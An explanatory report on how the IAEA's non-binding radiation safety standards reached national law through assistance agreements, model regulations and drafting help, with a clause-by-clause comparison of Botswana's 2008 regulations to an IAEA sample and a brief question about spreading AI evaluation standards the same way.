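# How voluntary IAEA safety standards entered national law through technical assistance, and whether AI evaluation standards could spread the same way

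## The IAEA's safety standards and its technical assistance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. Since 1957 it has helped countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, checked that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and published safety standards for work with radiation. States generally have no duty to follow these standards, but many national laws build on them, and the IAEA offers to help governments write such laws. It is uncertain whether this help explains why the standards entered national law, because governments have other reasons to adopt them, including trade, treaty duties and access to equipment.

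### Promotion and safety in one agency

The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, lists promotion and safety together among the agency's functions. Article III allows the agency to encourage research on atomic energy and its practical use, supply materials and equipment, and arrange the training of scientists, taking into account the needs of what the drafters of the 1950s called "under-developed areas". It also authorises the agency to set safety standards that protect people's health and keep the risk to lives and property low. The agency must apply these standards to its own operations and to operations that use materials, services or information it has provided. It may apply them to a state's other nuclear activities only on request, and it must respect states' sovereign rights throughout.

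Joining the two tasks makes practical sense because an agency that supplies a radiation source to a hospital shares some responsibility for the staff and patients around it. But the tasks can also conflict, since an agency that wants nuclear technology to spread has a reason to keep its safety rules from becoming a burden. Both concerns appear in the IAEA's long-term plan for the standards (IAEA, 2025), which aims for a high level of protection "without unduly limiting the operation of facilities".

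The IAEA's safety standards cover more than power reactors. The first, in 1958, dealt with the handling of radioisotopes, the radioactive forms of elements that hospitals, laboratories and factories use. The IAEA's *Safety standards* page lists medical uses of radiation, transport and waste alongside nuclear installations as activities that need standards. A country without reactors may still have radiotherapy machines, X-ray rooms and industrial gauges, and so need a radiation law. The agency therefore offers help with legislation to every member state, whatever the extent of its nuclear activities, according to its *Legislative assistance* page.

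### Fundamentals, Requirements and Guides

*Overview of the IAEA Safety Standards* (Nikolaki, 2025), presented at a training course in Tokyo, reports 133 published standards, about a fifth of them under revision. The standards fall into three levels.

| Level | Content | Typical verb | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Fundamentals | One safety objective and ten principles | must | Board of Governors |
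| Safety Requirements | Conditions to meet in order to protect people and the environment | shall | Board of Governors |
| Safety Guides | Recommended ways of meeting the Requirements | should | Director General |

The Board of Governors is the IAEA's executive body. The countries most advanced in nuclear technology hold designated seats on it, and the other members are elected. The Director General heads the staff.

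All three levels cover the role of government. One of the ten principles calls for an effective legal framework with an independent regulatory body. GSR Part 1, a volume of Requirements, sets out what that framework has to contain. GSG-12, a Guide, advises on how to organise and staff the regulatory body. The Basic Safety Standards, which are also Requirements, are the central text on radiation protection and the one that matters most for hospitals and industry.

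*The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, a short introduction by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, uses verbs to distinguish the lower two levels of the standards, Requirements and Guides. A country that departs from a Guide can still satisfy the Requirement behind it by an equivalent measure. The word "shall" in a Requirement states what a country must do to conform to the standard, although it reads like a legal command. Whether the country must conform at all depends on other instruments, chiefly the assistance agreement it signs when it receives technical help.

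### How the committees reach consensus

Tonhauser (2009), then head of the agency's nuclear and treaty law section, described in *IAEA Technical Standards Setting* how the agency set its safety standards. Standing committees, each covering a field such as radiation safety or transport, reviewed drafts with IAEA staff and adopted them by consensus. The Commission on Safety Standards sat above the committees, and the agency chose its 28 members for their technical competence. The agency had originally picked committee members the same way, but by 2009 it invited all member states to nominate them, to win broader adherence to the standards. The committees worked only in English, and lawyers took no part.

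Most of this still holds. Under the IAEA's *Terms of Reference of the Safety Standards Committees* for 2024–26, the committees remain open to all member states and still meet in English. The agency added a fifth committee, for emergency preparedness, in 2015. Members should consult at home and present a national view, which makes them closer to delegates than the hand-picked experts of the early years. The IAEA's *Terms of Reference Commission on Safety Standards* reserve seats on the Commission for senior officials of national regulatory organisations, so the people who settle the final text come from the bodies that will later use it. Tonhauser found the procedure for documents on nuclear security (protection against theft and sabotage) much looser than the one for safety, but according to a 2019 IAEA account, the agency brought security guidance into the same process of preparation and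 review in 2012.

There is little sign that the role of lawyers has changed. The IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020) divides the work of preparing a standard into fourteen steps, none of which is a legal review. A specialist on the staff checks each draft against the agency's mandate and policies, and governments may show drafts to their own lawyers. But technical specialists still write the standards for other technical specialists, so somebody has to turn them into law afterwards. Much of the IAEA's legislative help consists of that work.

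A new standard starts as a proposal that explains why it is needed and what it will cover. Once the committees and the Commission approve the proposal, IAEA staff and outside experts write a draft. The committees review it, all member states have 120 days to comment, and the committees review it again. The staff member in charge must enter every comment in a table and record how the new draft deals with it. If a state's comment conflicts with an observer organisation's, the state's comment takes precedence. If two committees disagree, their chairs try to settle the point, and the Commission resolves what the committees refer to it. After the Commission endorses them, the Fundamentals and Requirements go to the Board. Consensus here means that the committees have worked through the objections in writing until they are willing to let the text pass. A state that is not on the Board never votes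 on the text or signs it.

The minimum times for each step in the 2020 manual add up to between two and a half and a little over three and a half years for a volume of Requirements, depending mostly on drafting time. The Fundamentals, the top level of the standards, have taken longer. The Board asked in 1995 for a merger of three older Fundamentals texts, the staff began drafting meetings in 2000, and the IAEA published the result, *Fundamental Safety Principles*, in 2006. In its 2025 plan, the Commission wants a faster process, but it also wants the Fundamentals and Requirements to stay stable because member states may build them into national regulations.

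The committees are formally open, but countries do not all have the same influence. Governments normally pay for their own members to attend, though the agency can make exceptions, and a government may name a corresponding member who comments in writing instead. Tonhauser reported more than 120 members on the transport committee but only about 35 on each of the others. The countries that most needed help with a radiation law probably had less say in the standards than countries with large regulators.

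### Statute, regulation and licence condition

International standards can enter a legal system through statutes, regulations or licence conditions. A statute is an act of parliament, which in this field typically forbids work with radiation sources without a licence, creates the regulatory body and fixes penalties. A regulation is a more detailed rule that a ministry or an expert body issues under the statute, such as a limit on the dose a worker may receive in a year. A licence condition binds the holder of one licence. A hospital, for example, may have to keep a particular source in a particular room and name the person responsible for it. Some conditions are standard, however, and these function much like regulations. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to a nuclear site licence, according to the IET's *Legal framework of nuclear power*, a briefing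 from a British engineers' institution.

In the 2010 volume of its handbook for legislative drafters, the IAEA recommends a general statute that states the policy and assigns responsibilities but leaves the technical rules to the regulatory body, which can amend them more quickly. But some parliaments put a good deal of detail into the statute, and some governments legislate partly by decree. Anyone looking for the influence of IAEA standards therefore has to read regulations and decrees as well as statutes. GSR Part 1 will mostly influence statutes, because it concerns institutions, while the dose limits and duties of the Basic Safety Standards are more likely to appear in regulations.

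The regulatory body writes the detailed rules, examines applications, grants or refuses licences, inspects licence holders, and acts against those who break the rules. In a country without reactors, the licence holders are mainly hospitals, clinics and industrial firms.

### Drafting help, model texts and reviews

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme provides equipment, training and expert advice, and it covers much more than law. The kinds of help described below directly concern legislation and regulation.

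In the IAEA Bulletin in 2003, Carl Stoiber, a former US government lawyer, described how the agency helps countries draft nuclear laws. The country's own experts write the first draft. A nuclear lawyer chosen by the agency then comments on it, based on general drafting principles, the safety standards, and the treaties that the country has joined or might join. The two sides often meet in Vienna to go through the comments, and the country remains responsible for the wording.

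The IAEA first tried to write a single model law but gave up because it found national circumstances too different. Governments that had received its help later suggested that model wording would be useful, and the 2010 volume of the IAEA's *Handbook on Nuclear Law* supplies sample clauses for them to adapt. The agency also publishes model regulations, which contain the technical detail that a statute leaves out.

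In an IAEA review, foreign experts visit a country at its government's request, compare its arrangements with the standards, and make recommendations that the government is free to reject. The main review for regulatory bodies is the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission. Under the 2025 plan, recurring findings from such missions should also inform revisions of the standards.

### What adoption can mean, and what might cause it

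People who call the standards widely adopted may mean any of three outcomes. The first is transposition, in which a country writes an international rule into national law. If a country's rules follow the IAEA text without an international duty to do so, the standards are their de facto basis. The second is a working regulator, whose staff issue licences, carry out inspections and impose penalties. The third is safer practice, such as lower doses for workers and patients and fewer lost radioactive sources.

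A nuclear law, an active regulator and safer practice do not guarantee one another. A parliament can pass a law and never fund the inspectors. A busy regulator may work from rules that omit the most dangerous practices in the country. A hospital may become safer because it bought a newer machine, with no change in the law. Stoiber considered implementation more important than enactment, and warned that a law simply copied from another state was unlikely to achieve its objective.

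Claims of success often concern something weaker than any of the three. Tonhauser argued that adherence to non-binding texts had sometimes exceeded adherence to treaties, citing a code of conduct on radioactive sources. From 2003 to early 2009, 94 states made a political commitment to the code, while only ten agreed to be bound by the Convention on Nuclear Safety. But the count leaves out every state that joined the convention in its first nine years, from 1994. The convention also deals with nuclear power plants, which most countries do not have. And a political commitment is a promise to act, which may not lead to a law or an inspection.

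Even where a national law plainly follows the IAEA text, the state might have adopted the standards without help. Stoiber himself listed several other motives. A supplier may refuse to send nuclear material or equipment to a country without adequate legal controls. Rules that differ from the accepted ones can obstruct trade and cooperation, and some treaties oblige their parties to have a legislative framework. Some countries also use the standards on their own initiative. ONR used them as a benchmark when it reviewed its principles for assessing nuclear facilities in Britain, and its account doesn't mention IAEA help.

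The IAEA gives legislative assistance on request, which also makes the effect of that assistance hard to judge. A government that requests help has probably already decided to legislate, so the rate of adoption among recipients would be high even if the assistance had changed nothing. The assistance may still have had a smaller effect, such as bringing a law forward by some years or leading drafters to use the IAEA text when they would otherwise have copied a neighbouring country's law.

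The same question arises for AI evaluation standards, which are agreed specifications for testing an AI system, scoring it and reporting the result. No treaty prescribes a common set, and many governments have few specialists, so expert help looks like one way these standards could spread. The nuclear record supports that idea only to the extent that states adopted the IAEA's standards because of the help they received, rather than because of trade or treaty pressure.

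## What the legal texts oblige states to do

Apart from treaties and transport rules, a state's duty to follow the IAEA safety standards comes from one sentence in the agreement it signs to receive technical assistance. That sentence covers only the activities that use the assistance, which may involve just one machine in one hospital. The duty is therefore much narrower than the national radiation laws it might help to explain, which usually cover every hospital, factory and laboratory in the country.

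### The Statute, the circular and the agreement

Article III.A.6 of the Statute, the provision on safety standards, gives powers and tasks to the agency but places no duty on member states. *International law and nuclear energy* (1995), by the IAEA officials ElBaradei, Nwogugu and Rames, explains that a state receiving technical assistance or help with a reactor project must sign an agreement to apply the agency's standards to the assisted operations. The standards are recommendations for everything else the state does with radiation.

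The agreement for technical assistance is the IAEA's *Revised Supplementary Agreement Concerning the Provision of Technical Assistance*, a standard text of a few pages with blanks for the country's name. Under Article II, the government "shall apply" the Safety Standards and Measures defined in a circular called INFCIRC/18/Rev.1 to operations that use the assistance. It must do the same with the applicable safety standards established under that circular, "as they may be revised from time to time". The circular dates from April 1976, according to the IAEA listing, and revises a set of health and safety measures from 1960.

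A government that signed in 1989 agreed to apply the standards of that time. Because of the wording about revisions, it must now apply the Basic Safety Standards of 2014, though no minister or parliament in that country had to approve the change.

Article II is also stricter than the clause on physical protection against theft and sabotage, which only requires the government to "be guided by" the agency's recommendations. But some of what a government must apply under Article II is itself advice, since Safety Guides use the word "should". The 1960 measures dealt with this problem by requiring a state to comply with the basic standards and the specialised regulations, but only to "endeavour" to achieve the conditions recommended in codes of practice.

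On 28 November 2024, 146 states had assistance agreements (IAEA, 2024), up from the 141 the IAEA counted at the end of 2019. The five additions were Brunei, Comoros, The Gambia, Cabo Verde and Grenada. The 146 include now-wealthy countries such as Spain, South Korea and Singapore, but not the United States, France, Japan or India. Some of the largest users of nuclear technology therefore never took on the duty in Article II, so something else must explain any use they make of the standards.

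The dates on the list also suggest that signing an agreement did not by itself produce a working system of law and regulation. Two dozen of the agreements, including those of Ghana, Kenya and Sudan, date from 1989. Yet the IAEA reported in its Bulletin in 2006 that its advisory teams had made more than 60 visits between 1984 and 1995 and found widespread weaknesses in radiation protection. In 1996 the agency invited countries with known weaknesses to seek help, and more than 50 responded. Many of them had presumably signed assistance agreements years earlier, because a state had to sign one to receive assistance.

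### The measures of 1960

The IAEA developed its safety rules at the same time as its safeguards, the system of reports and inspections meant to keep nuclear material out of weapons. *The Relevance and Method of Application of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 1959) treated health and safety standards as a separate task under the agency's Statute. Historians have since stressed the close connection between the two. In *Sharing the “safe” atom?* (2022), Creager and Rentetzi argue that radiation standards, together with technical assistance to decolonising countries, became part of the effort to "safeguard" the atom and were tied to Cold War politics. On this account, the agency used standards both to protect people and to influence which materials and practices spread.

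The IAEA was also not the obvious body to write the safety standards. Rentetzi's *The Politics of Radiation Protection* describes how the agency, which she regards as primarily political and diplomatic, gradually displaced three others from the lead in radiation protection: the World Health Organization, the International Labour Organization and the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an expert body that had issued recommendations since 1928. The World Health Organization's first director, Brock Chisholm, had wanted to treat radiation protection as part of a human right to health. According to the historian Linda Richards, whose research Rentetzi introduces, that approach lost out to American models of risk.

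The Board of Governors approved the IAEA's first rules, *The Agency's Health and Safety Measures* (1960), on 31 March 1960. Under these rules, the agency was to base its basic standards as far as possible on the ICRP's recommendations. Until it had issued its own standards, it would judge a state's proposals against those recommendations and the standards of United Nations bodies, such as the International Labour Organisation's model code for factories.

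The 1960 rules applied to an "assisted operation", meaning one for which the agency gave or arranged materials, services, equipment, facilities or information. A state asking for help described the operation and, where appropriate, named the safety standards it proposed to use. The agency then decided whether the operation needed safety standards. The rules exempted work with very small amounts of radioactive material, and also assistance that contributed little to building or running a radiation device.

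If the operation did need standards, the state could apply the agency's or use others that were consistent with them and equally effective. The agency judged whether the alternatives qualified and could ask for changes. It promised states "great latitude" to keep their own systems where these were adequate. So a state could meet its obligation without copying any IAEA wording, provided it reached the same level of protection. Similar wording in a national law is more informative because the 1960 duty did not require it.

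Within a year, and annually after that, the state had to send the agency a report listing every exposure above the applicable standards and accounting for the radioactive material it had released or disposed of as waste. It also had to notify the agency of any major incident within 48 hours of detecting it. A major incident was defined as an exposure above 12 rem (120 millisieverts) or a failure that might cause such an exposure. If the state's own inspectors examined the operation, the state had to give the agency copies of their reports.

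The agency could supervise more hazardous operations more closely. Above a threshold of radioactivity or expected dose, it could ask for details of the equipment, the site, staff training and how the state planned to supervise the work. It could also inspect up to twice a year. A cobalt radiotherapy machine, whose source typically holds thousands of curies (the unit of radioactivity then in use), would have been far above the threshold. Operations below the threshold had no routine inspections, but the agency could inspect any operation covered by the standards after a major incident or on the Board's instruction.

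These powers came with limits that look like concessions to governments wary of foreign inspectors. The state assumed all responsibility for safety measures, and the agency accepted no liability. The agency also had to consult the state before changing the standards for an operation already under way, unless the state had waived that right. The published text doesn't record the bargaining, so it can't show which governments objected or what they wanted instead.

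An archived IAEA agreement for a project in Hong Kong, concluded some time after April 1966, committed the government to apply "all pertinent Agency safety standards" to the operations covered, report overexposures and major incidents, and pass on the results of its own inspections. The safety clause did not repeat the rules' duty to report waste or mention visits by agency inspectors.

That agreement concerned a particular project, whereas the present kind, which follows rules the Board approved in 1979, covers all the technical assistance a government receives. Its safety article contains no reporting duties or inspection rights, so any that apply must come from the 1976 circular.

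### One hospital, two machines

Suppose a public hospital receives a cobalt radiotherapy machine through the IAEA, while a private clinic buys a similar one from a manufacturer. Article II applies only to the hospital's machine, because treating patients with it is an operation that uses the assistance.

The standards also cover a hospital's daily work. *International System for Radiation Protection, IAEA Safety Standards, IAEA Resources*, a set of IAEA training slides by Rizk, lists what the Basic Safety Standards require of medical facilities. A medical physicist must supervise the calibration of the machine. Only staff with the right specialist training may take responsibility for treatment. If the hospital treats the wrong patient or gives a dose substantially different from the one prescribed, it must promptly investigate and keep a written record of the cause and the remedy.

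| | Machine supplied through the IAEA | Machine the clinic bought itself |
|---|---|---|
| Duty under Article II | The government must apply the standards to its use | None |
| Ownership | Passes to the government once customs releases the machine | As the clinic and the seller agree |
| Responsibility for use, storage and disposal | The government, under Article V | Depends on national law |
| IAEA check before purchase | Yes, on the country's safety arrangements | None |

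Patients and staff face the same dangers in both buildings, and a lost cobalt source is equally dangerous no matter who paid for it. But the agreement leaves regulation of the clinic to national law, so if the country has no radiation law, the clinic may have no specific rules to follow.

In principle, a government could satisfy Article II by having the health ministry issue binding instructions to the one hospital and send a physicist to check that it followed them. But the Basic Safety Standards also place duties on the state. According to Rizk's slides, the government must establish a legal and regulatory framework, and a regulatory body must adopt regulations and a system for implementing them. Once a country has a regulatory body with trained inspectors, it makes little sense to confine them to donated machines. Two sets of rules for identical equipment would also be hard to defend to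 the hospital. One law for all such machines, donated or not, therefore seems the practical answer, but this is an inference, and the agreement does not require it.

Some IAEA documents support regulating radiation sources throughout a country. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Cooperation in Nuclear, Radiation, Transport Safety* (2004), a policy paper for the Board, proposed establishing a regulatory framework in every country that received assistance. The framework was to include a law, a regulatory body, and an inventory of the country's radiation sources and installations. An inventory that left out private clinics wouldn't be useful to a regulator. An IAEA article about legislation for radiotherapy also describes a country where a new law allowed the authorities to regulate sources in mining and construction as well as in health care.

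From 1996, countries in the agency's programme for improving radiation protection needed six years on average to put a law and a regulatory system in place, according to the IAEA Bulletin. Elections, wars and changes of minister interrupted the work. The time this took also suggests that instructions for a single hospital were not enough to obtain equipment, since governments would otherwise have had little reason to spend so long on legislation.

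Still, this evidence shows what the agency encouraged more clearly than why governments agreed. The 2004 paper was partly a response to the new code of conduct on radioactive sources and to fears of their malicious use, both of which were reasons to want nationwide control that had nothing to do with Article II. The conditions for assistance that the IAEA described in 2006 were also narrower than nationwide control. A country had to show adequate safety "for the desired technology", which might not cover its other uses of radiation. None of these documents records a government choosing a general law because a clause about donated equipment had made a partial one impractical.

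### What happens if a state ignores the clause

Under Article VI of the assistance agreement, either side can take a dispute to arbitration if negotiation fails. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a chairman. If one side refuses to appoint an arbitrator, the other can ask the Secretary-General of the United Nations to do so, which prevents a government from blocking the case by doing nothing. The award is final, but the agreement sets no penalty for failing to apply the standards, and arbitration is a cumbersome way to enforce routine requirements such as calibrating a hospital's machine.

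The Statute provides stronger remedies. Under Article XII, if a state does not correct a breach within a reasonable time, the Board may suspend or end the assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment. Under Article XIX, the agency may also suspend a persistent offender's membership rights. These powers suit a dispute over diverted nuclear material better than one over poor radiation protection. By the time a fault appears in a machine supplied to a hospital, the machine belongs to the government and patients may depend on it. Taking it away would end their treatment, and cutting off other assistance could stop training that the hospital's staff need.

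The IAEA has more influence before it buys anything. Under the conditions described in 2006, it would approve the purchase of a radiation source only for a country that demonstrated adequate safety when it made the request. This went further than Article II, because the country had to have its safety arrangements in place before the assisted operation began. A government could ask for a peer review by a team of four to six foreign experts. The IAEA described this review as directly linked to the supply of sources and as an incentive to meet the main requirements of the Basic Safety Standards.

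A later set of IAEA training slides, *TC Programme Implementation*, describes a similar rule that uses the Radiation Safety Information Management System (RASIMS), the agency's database of how far national arrangements match its standards. According to the slides, the purchase of radioactive sources "will not be approved" if the country's safety arrangements are inadequate, or if its information in RASIMS is missing or out of date. A country with a good law but an outdated entry would therefore not get approval. As worded, the rule would not cover a linear accelerator, a radiotherapy machine that produces its beam electrically rather than from a radioactive source.

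The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), an outside organisation that promotes better security for nuclear material, also describes safety as a condition of supply. In *Strengthening the Coordination of International Organisations and Programmes* (2023), it complained that some IAEA projects still supplied powerful radioactive sources while other donors were paying to replace such sources with different technology. It added that countries could obtain these sources as long as they met the required safety standards and security recommendations.

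The agency has a stated policy of withholding sources on safety grounds, but its 2006 account and its slides do not name a country that it turned down. The rule may have worked without formal refusals, if officials postponed requests until countries were ready or governments held back requests they expected to fail. The agency may also have applied the rule leniently. A published list of refused and delayed requests, with the reason for each, would help show which happened. The slides attribute failed projects mainly to a different obstacle, sites that are not ready. In their example, the machine sits in unsuitable storage, exposed to concrete dust, because the shielded room it needs is unfinished.

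### Whether the standards are binding in practice

Legal scholars disagree about how much force the standards have outside operations the IAEA assists. Vorotilina and Grigoriev (2026) argue in *The IAEA as a subject of forming norms*, an article in the Siberian Law Herald, that the standards are formally recommendations but "de facto mandatory" when applied. They see this as hybrid regulation, in which states harmonise their laws around texts that do not formally bind them.

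Veuchelen (2009), in *The legal value of general principles, technical norms and standards*, was more sceptical about European nuclear safety law. He agreed that non-binding principles and standards reappear in national law and in licensing procedures. But he argued that most are never transposed, and that it remains doubtful how well states harmonise and implement the standards or check that they are followed. He also asked whether a system that relies so heavily on non-binding rules is democratic and transparent enough for such an important industry.

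The disagreement is partly about what to count. A country could base its whole radiation law on the IAEA's Basic Safety Standards and still have written only a small share of the IAEA's documents into law, if it left out the Guides on reactor design and waste disposal. Veuchelen's article also covers rules that industry sets for itself, so his judgement about the larger part may not apply to the IAEA's standards alone.

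"De facto mandatory" is also ambiguous. It could mean that most states follow the standards, in which case the standards could be the de facto basis of national law only because drafters found them useful. It could also mean that states face consequences if they depart from the standards, which would need evidence. The purchasing rules are some evidence of this for countries that want radioactive sources through the agency, but not for a country that buys its own equipment and never asks for help. Such a country may still face the pressure from suppliers that Stoiber described, but that pressure comes from outside the assistance programme and is for an adequate law more than for any particular wording.

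Veuchelen described nuclear law as an early example of law that works through incentives, using technical cooperation and peer review. That description fits the purchasing rules fairly well. On that view, the law's influence on a government depends on how much the government wants what the agency offers, which will differ between a country waiting for its first radiotherapy machine and one with its own nuclear industry.

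ElBaradei and his colleagues limit the mandatory effect of the Basic Safety Standards to activities carried out with IAEA assistance. IAEA staff have sometimes been less exact. Rizk's slides, for example, call the standards mandatory for member states that receive technical assistance, which could suggest that a country that accepts one machine must apply them to all its activities.

Some nuclear lawyers look for a middle position in the International Court of Justice's 2010 judgment in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay. The court held that guidelines from international technical bodies were not formally binding, but that a state had to take them into account, where relevant, so that its own rules were compatible with them. Applied to radiation, that reasoning would give the IAEA standards some legal weight even in a country that had never received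 assistance.

But the court was interpreting the two countries' 1975 treaty on the river, which required them to adopt rules in keeping, where relevant, with the recommendations of international technical bodies. The duty to take guidelines into account came from that clause, and the judgment does not establish a similar duty for states that have made no such promise. The IAEA's assistance agreement is also a binding text that refers to non-binding standards. Its wording is stronger, because the government must apply the standards and not merely keep its rules compatible with them. But it covers only the operations that use the assistance, while the river treaty governed the rules each country made to protect the river.

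## From standard to model regulation to national law: comparing the texts

States have no general duty to copy the IAEA's wording, so a national regulation that matches it sentence by sentence is good evidence that the drafters copied it. Botswana's 2008 radiation regulations match an IAEA sample so closely that they include an invitation for applicants to follow guidance from the Pan American Health Organization, although Botswana is in southern Africa. Comparing the texts also shows that some clauses lost or reversed their meaning when they were written into law.

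### Model texts for drafters

The IAEA's main texts for statutes are the two volumes of its *Handbook on Nuclear Law*. The 2003 volume explains the principles of nuclear law and gives drafters a checklist of issues, with references to treaties and guidance. Drafters had to turn each item into a clause themselves, which the IAEA later acknowledged could be difficult for people without a background in nuclear technology or nuclear law.

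The 2010 volume, which Stoiber and Tonhauser wrote with two colleagues, supplies such clauses. Its chapters combine a short explanation with model provisions, for example on setting up the regulatory body, issuing licences or appealing against a regulator's decision. It also covers liability for accidents and controls on exports. Governments still have to fit the clauses to their own drafting practice, economy and nuclear programme, but the IAEA wanted national laws to be as consistent as possible because nuclear materials and risks cross borders.

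The IAEA has also published separate models for regulations. An early one is in an appendix to the IAEA's *Organization and implementation of a national regulatory infrastructure* (1999), a report connected with a project to improve radiation protection in 51 member states. The appendix contains a sample law with 12 articles and sample regulations with 105. Bracketed blanks mark where a country should insert details such as the name of its regulator. Notes between the articles explain what to adapt, and warn that many requirements are very broad and that each country must add detailed rules suited to its own conditions. The IAEA also drew on generic regulations that a Latin American cooperation programme drafted in 1997, so some of the sample's wording may have come from regulators in that region.

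The 1999 report also links assistance to nationwide regulation more directly than the assistance agreement does. The IAEA and its co-sponsors expected states that received their help to implement the Basic Safety Standards or equivalent ones. They believed that only "an adequate radiation safety infrastructure", meaning laws, a regulator and supporting experts, could ensure this.

In December 2013 the IAEA published a newer set, *Model Regulations for the Use of Radiation Sources* (TECDOC-1732). Its about 85 pages of provisions cover radiation sources in medicine, industry, research, agriculture and education, and the waste they produce, but not waste from reactors or the rest of the nuclear fuel cycle. The provisions follow the interim edition of the current Basic Safety Standards, so a country that starts from them gets the newer rules. It must still adapt them to local conditions, its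 technical resources and its number of facilities. The IAEA also offers them as a benchmark for existing regulations.

Officials at the IAEA's drafting school write the regulations themselves. According to the IAEA's *School of Drafting Regulations on Nuclear Safety and Security* page, they attend workshops and take online modules in which they look for gaps in their national rules and draft or revise regulations within their own legal framework. The school has standard programmes for radiation, nuclear, transport and waste safety and for emergencies. Another programme combines radiation safety with the security of radioactive material, and its participants work through six IAEA documents, including GSR Part 1 and the Basic Safety Standards. The technical cooperation programme has paid for some of the courses. Officials leave with at most a draft, which their government must then adopt.

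When officials write their own draft, it may share little wording with any model regulation, even if the standards determined most of its content. Comparing texts will therefore tend to understate the influence of training and overstate the influence of ready-made clauses.

### Botswana's regulations and the 1999 sample

Botswana's *Radiation Protection Regulations* of 13 June 2008 predate the 2013 model, TECDOC-1732, by more than five years, so they cannot be based on it. They are almost certainly based on the 1999 sample. The 102 regulations mostly follow the order and headings of the sample's 105 articles, and whole paragraphs differ only in spelling and in the name of the regulator. The clause requiring people to get authorisation before they use radiation is typical.

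| Element | IAEA sample, Article 17 | Botswana, regulation 14 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must apply | "any legal person intending to engage in a practice or possess a radiation source" | The same words | Identical |
| Who decides | The Regulatory Authority | The Board, with supporting information going to the Inspectorate | Adapted |
| Form of permission | Registration or licence | Registration or licence | Identical |
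| Uses that always need a licence | Industrial irradiation, processing of radioactive substances, medical and industrial radiography | The same list | Identical |
| Deadline for existing users | 90 days | None in this clause | Missing |
| Evidence from the applicant | Expected exposures, a safety assessment if the regulator requires one, and planned discharges | The same list | Identical |
| Medical uses | Qualifications of the practitioners who may prescribe exposure | The same | Identical |

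The 2014 Basic Safety Standards keep the choice between registration (a simpler permission for lower-risk uses) and a full licence, so Botswana's text is still current on this point.

The sample gives all powers to a single Regulatory Authority, but Botswana divides them between a Board and a Radiation Protection Inspectorate, so the drafters had to choose between the two each time they replaced the name. Their choices were inconsistent. Under regulation 14, people apply to the Board, but the definitions describe an authorisation as a permission from the Inspectorate. The drafters also missed a replacement in the schedule on dose limits, which still refers to "the Regulatory Authority".

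The drafters also adopted the sample's articles without its explanatory notes. The IAEA expected countries using the sample to have few sources suitable for registration, so most of the sample's articles place duties only on licensees. According to one of the notes, a country that uses registration should apply the same duties to registered users. Botswana kept registration in regulation 14 but defined a licensee as the holder of a licence. Registered users have the general duties in regulation 6, but many of the detailed duties may not apply to them.

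Another note recommends licensing radiotherapy in two stages, with permission to build and then permission to operate. It adds that the regulator may want to forbid a hospital from buying a source until the hospital can store it safely. That would help prevent equipment from arriving before its room is ready, the problem shown in the IAEA's training slides. Regulation 14 has no equivalent.

The dose limits are equally close to the sample. The table gives them in millisieverts (mSv) a year, alongside the current standard's limits.

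| Limit | IAEA sample (1999) | Botswana (2008) | Basic Safety Standards (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, whole body, five-year average | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Worker, whole body, any single year | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Worker, lens of the eye | 150 | 150 | 20 on average over five years, and at most 50 in any one |
| Worker, hands, feet or skin | 500 | 50 | 500 |
| Trainee aged 16 to 18, lens of the eye | 50 | 50 | 20 |
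| Trainee aged 16 to 18, hands, feet or skin | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Member of the public, whole body | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Botswana's figures differ from the sample's in only one row. An adult worker's hands, feet or skin may receive 50 mSv, less than the 150 mSv allowed for a sixteen-year-old trainee. Somebody probably dropped a zero from 500 when drafting the regulations or typing the published copy.

### Clauses that changed their meaning

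Several other differences affect what people must do. Under Article 3 of the sample, the regulations "shall apply" when a licence holder responds to an emergency involving its own sources. Regulation 3 in Botswana has almost the same sentence, but with "shall not apply". The change may have been deliberate, because the drafters also gave the regulation a new heading about exemption. But Part XIII of the Botswana regulations sets out at length what licence holders must do in an emergency.

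The sample regulation forbids emergency workers to exceed the highest yearly dose limit except to save life, prevent serious injury or avert a catastrophe. Botswana's version, Regulation 98, omits the word "except", so taken literally, it bans exceeding the limit for those very purposes. But its next paragraph requires anyone who may exceed the limit to be a volunteer, which makes sense only if the exception exists. Botswana's version also omits the sample's targets for rescue work, which are to keep doses below twice the yearly limit, or below ten times the limit when saving lives.

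In regulation 19, a change in layout altered the meaning. The sample requires licence holders to keep individual doses, the number of people exposed and the likelihood of exposure as low as reasonably achievable. An aside exempts treatment doses, since radiotherapy works by giving a high dose. Botswana's drafters broke the sentence into a lettered list after the word "except", so the number of people exposed and the likelihood of exposure now appear among the exceptions.

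An inspector could still work out what the drafters intended, and a court might well read the clauses that way. But a hospital's lawyer could rely on the literal text, and a regulator with little legal support would have to argue for the intended meaning.

Some cross-references are wrong too. Botswana's regulation 12 refers to regulation 3 for the radiation sources it covers, but regulation 3 doesn't list any such sources, while Article 3 of the sample does. For temporary changes to the dose limits in special circumstances, the sample refers to Article 42, although the provision is Article 41. Botswana's text makes a similar mistake, referring to regulation 40 when the provision is regulation 38. Such errors are better evidence of copying than similar correct sentences are, because two drafters working separately from the Basic Safety Standards could easily write those.

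The drafters also made deliberate changes. They replaced "reasonably achievable" with "reasonably practicable", a phrase common in English-speaking legal systems. The sample allows a permission to be suspended or withdrawn if a breach isn't corrected, but Botswana requires the Inspectorate to modify, suspend or withdraw it. The drafters also added a scale of penalties, with a maximum of 500,000 pula and ten years in prison.

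### Botswana's clause on international guides

Many requirements in Botswana's regulations state a result, such as properly calibrated equipment, without prescribing how to achieve it. Regulation 99, the only provision in the part on international guides, lets an applicant propose to meet a requirement by following recommendations from the IAEA, the World Health Organization, the Pan American Health Organization or another international body. The applicant must identify the document, the part it wants to use and the requirement that part is meant to satisfy. For example, a clinic could propose an IAEA guide on radiotherapy quality checks as its own procedure.

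This wording comes almost unchanged from the IAEA sample, which the Pan American organisation had co-sponsored. A note in the sample suggests the clause was useful because many of the countries using it would lack the resources to analyse equipment safety themselves. They could rely instead on industrial standards together with detailed specifications from international guides.

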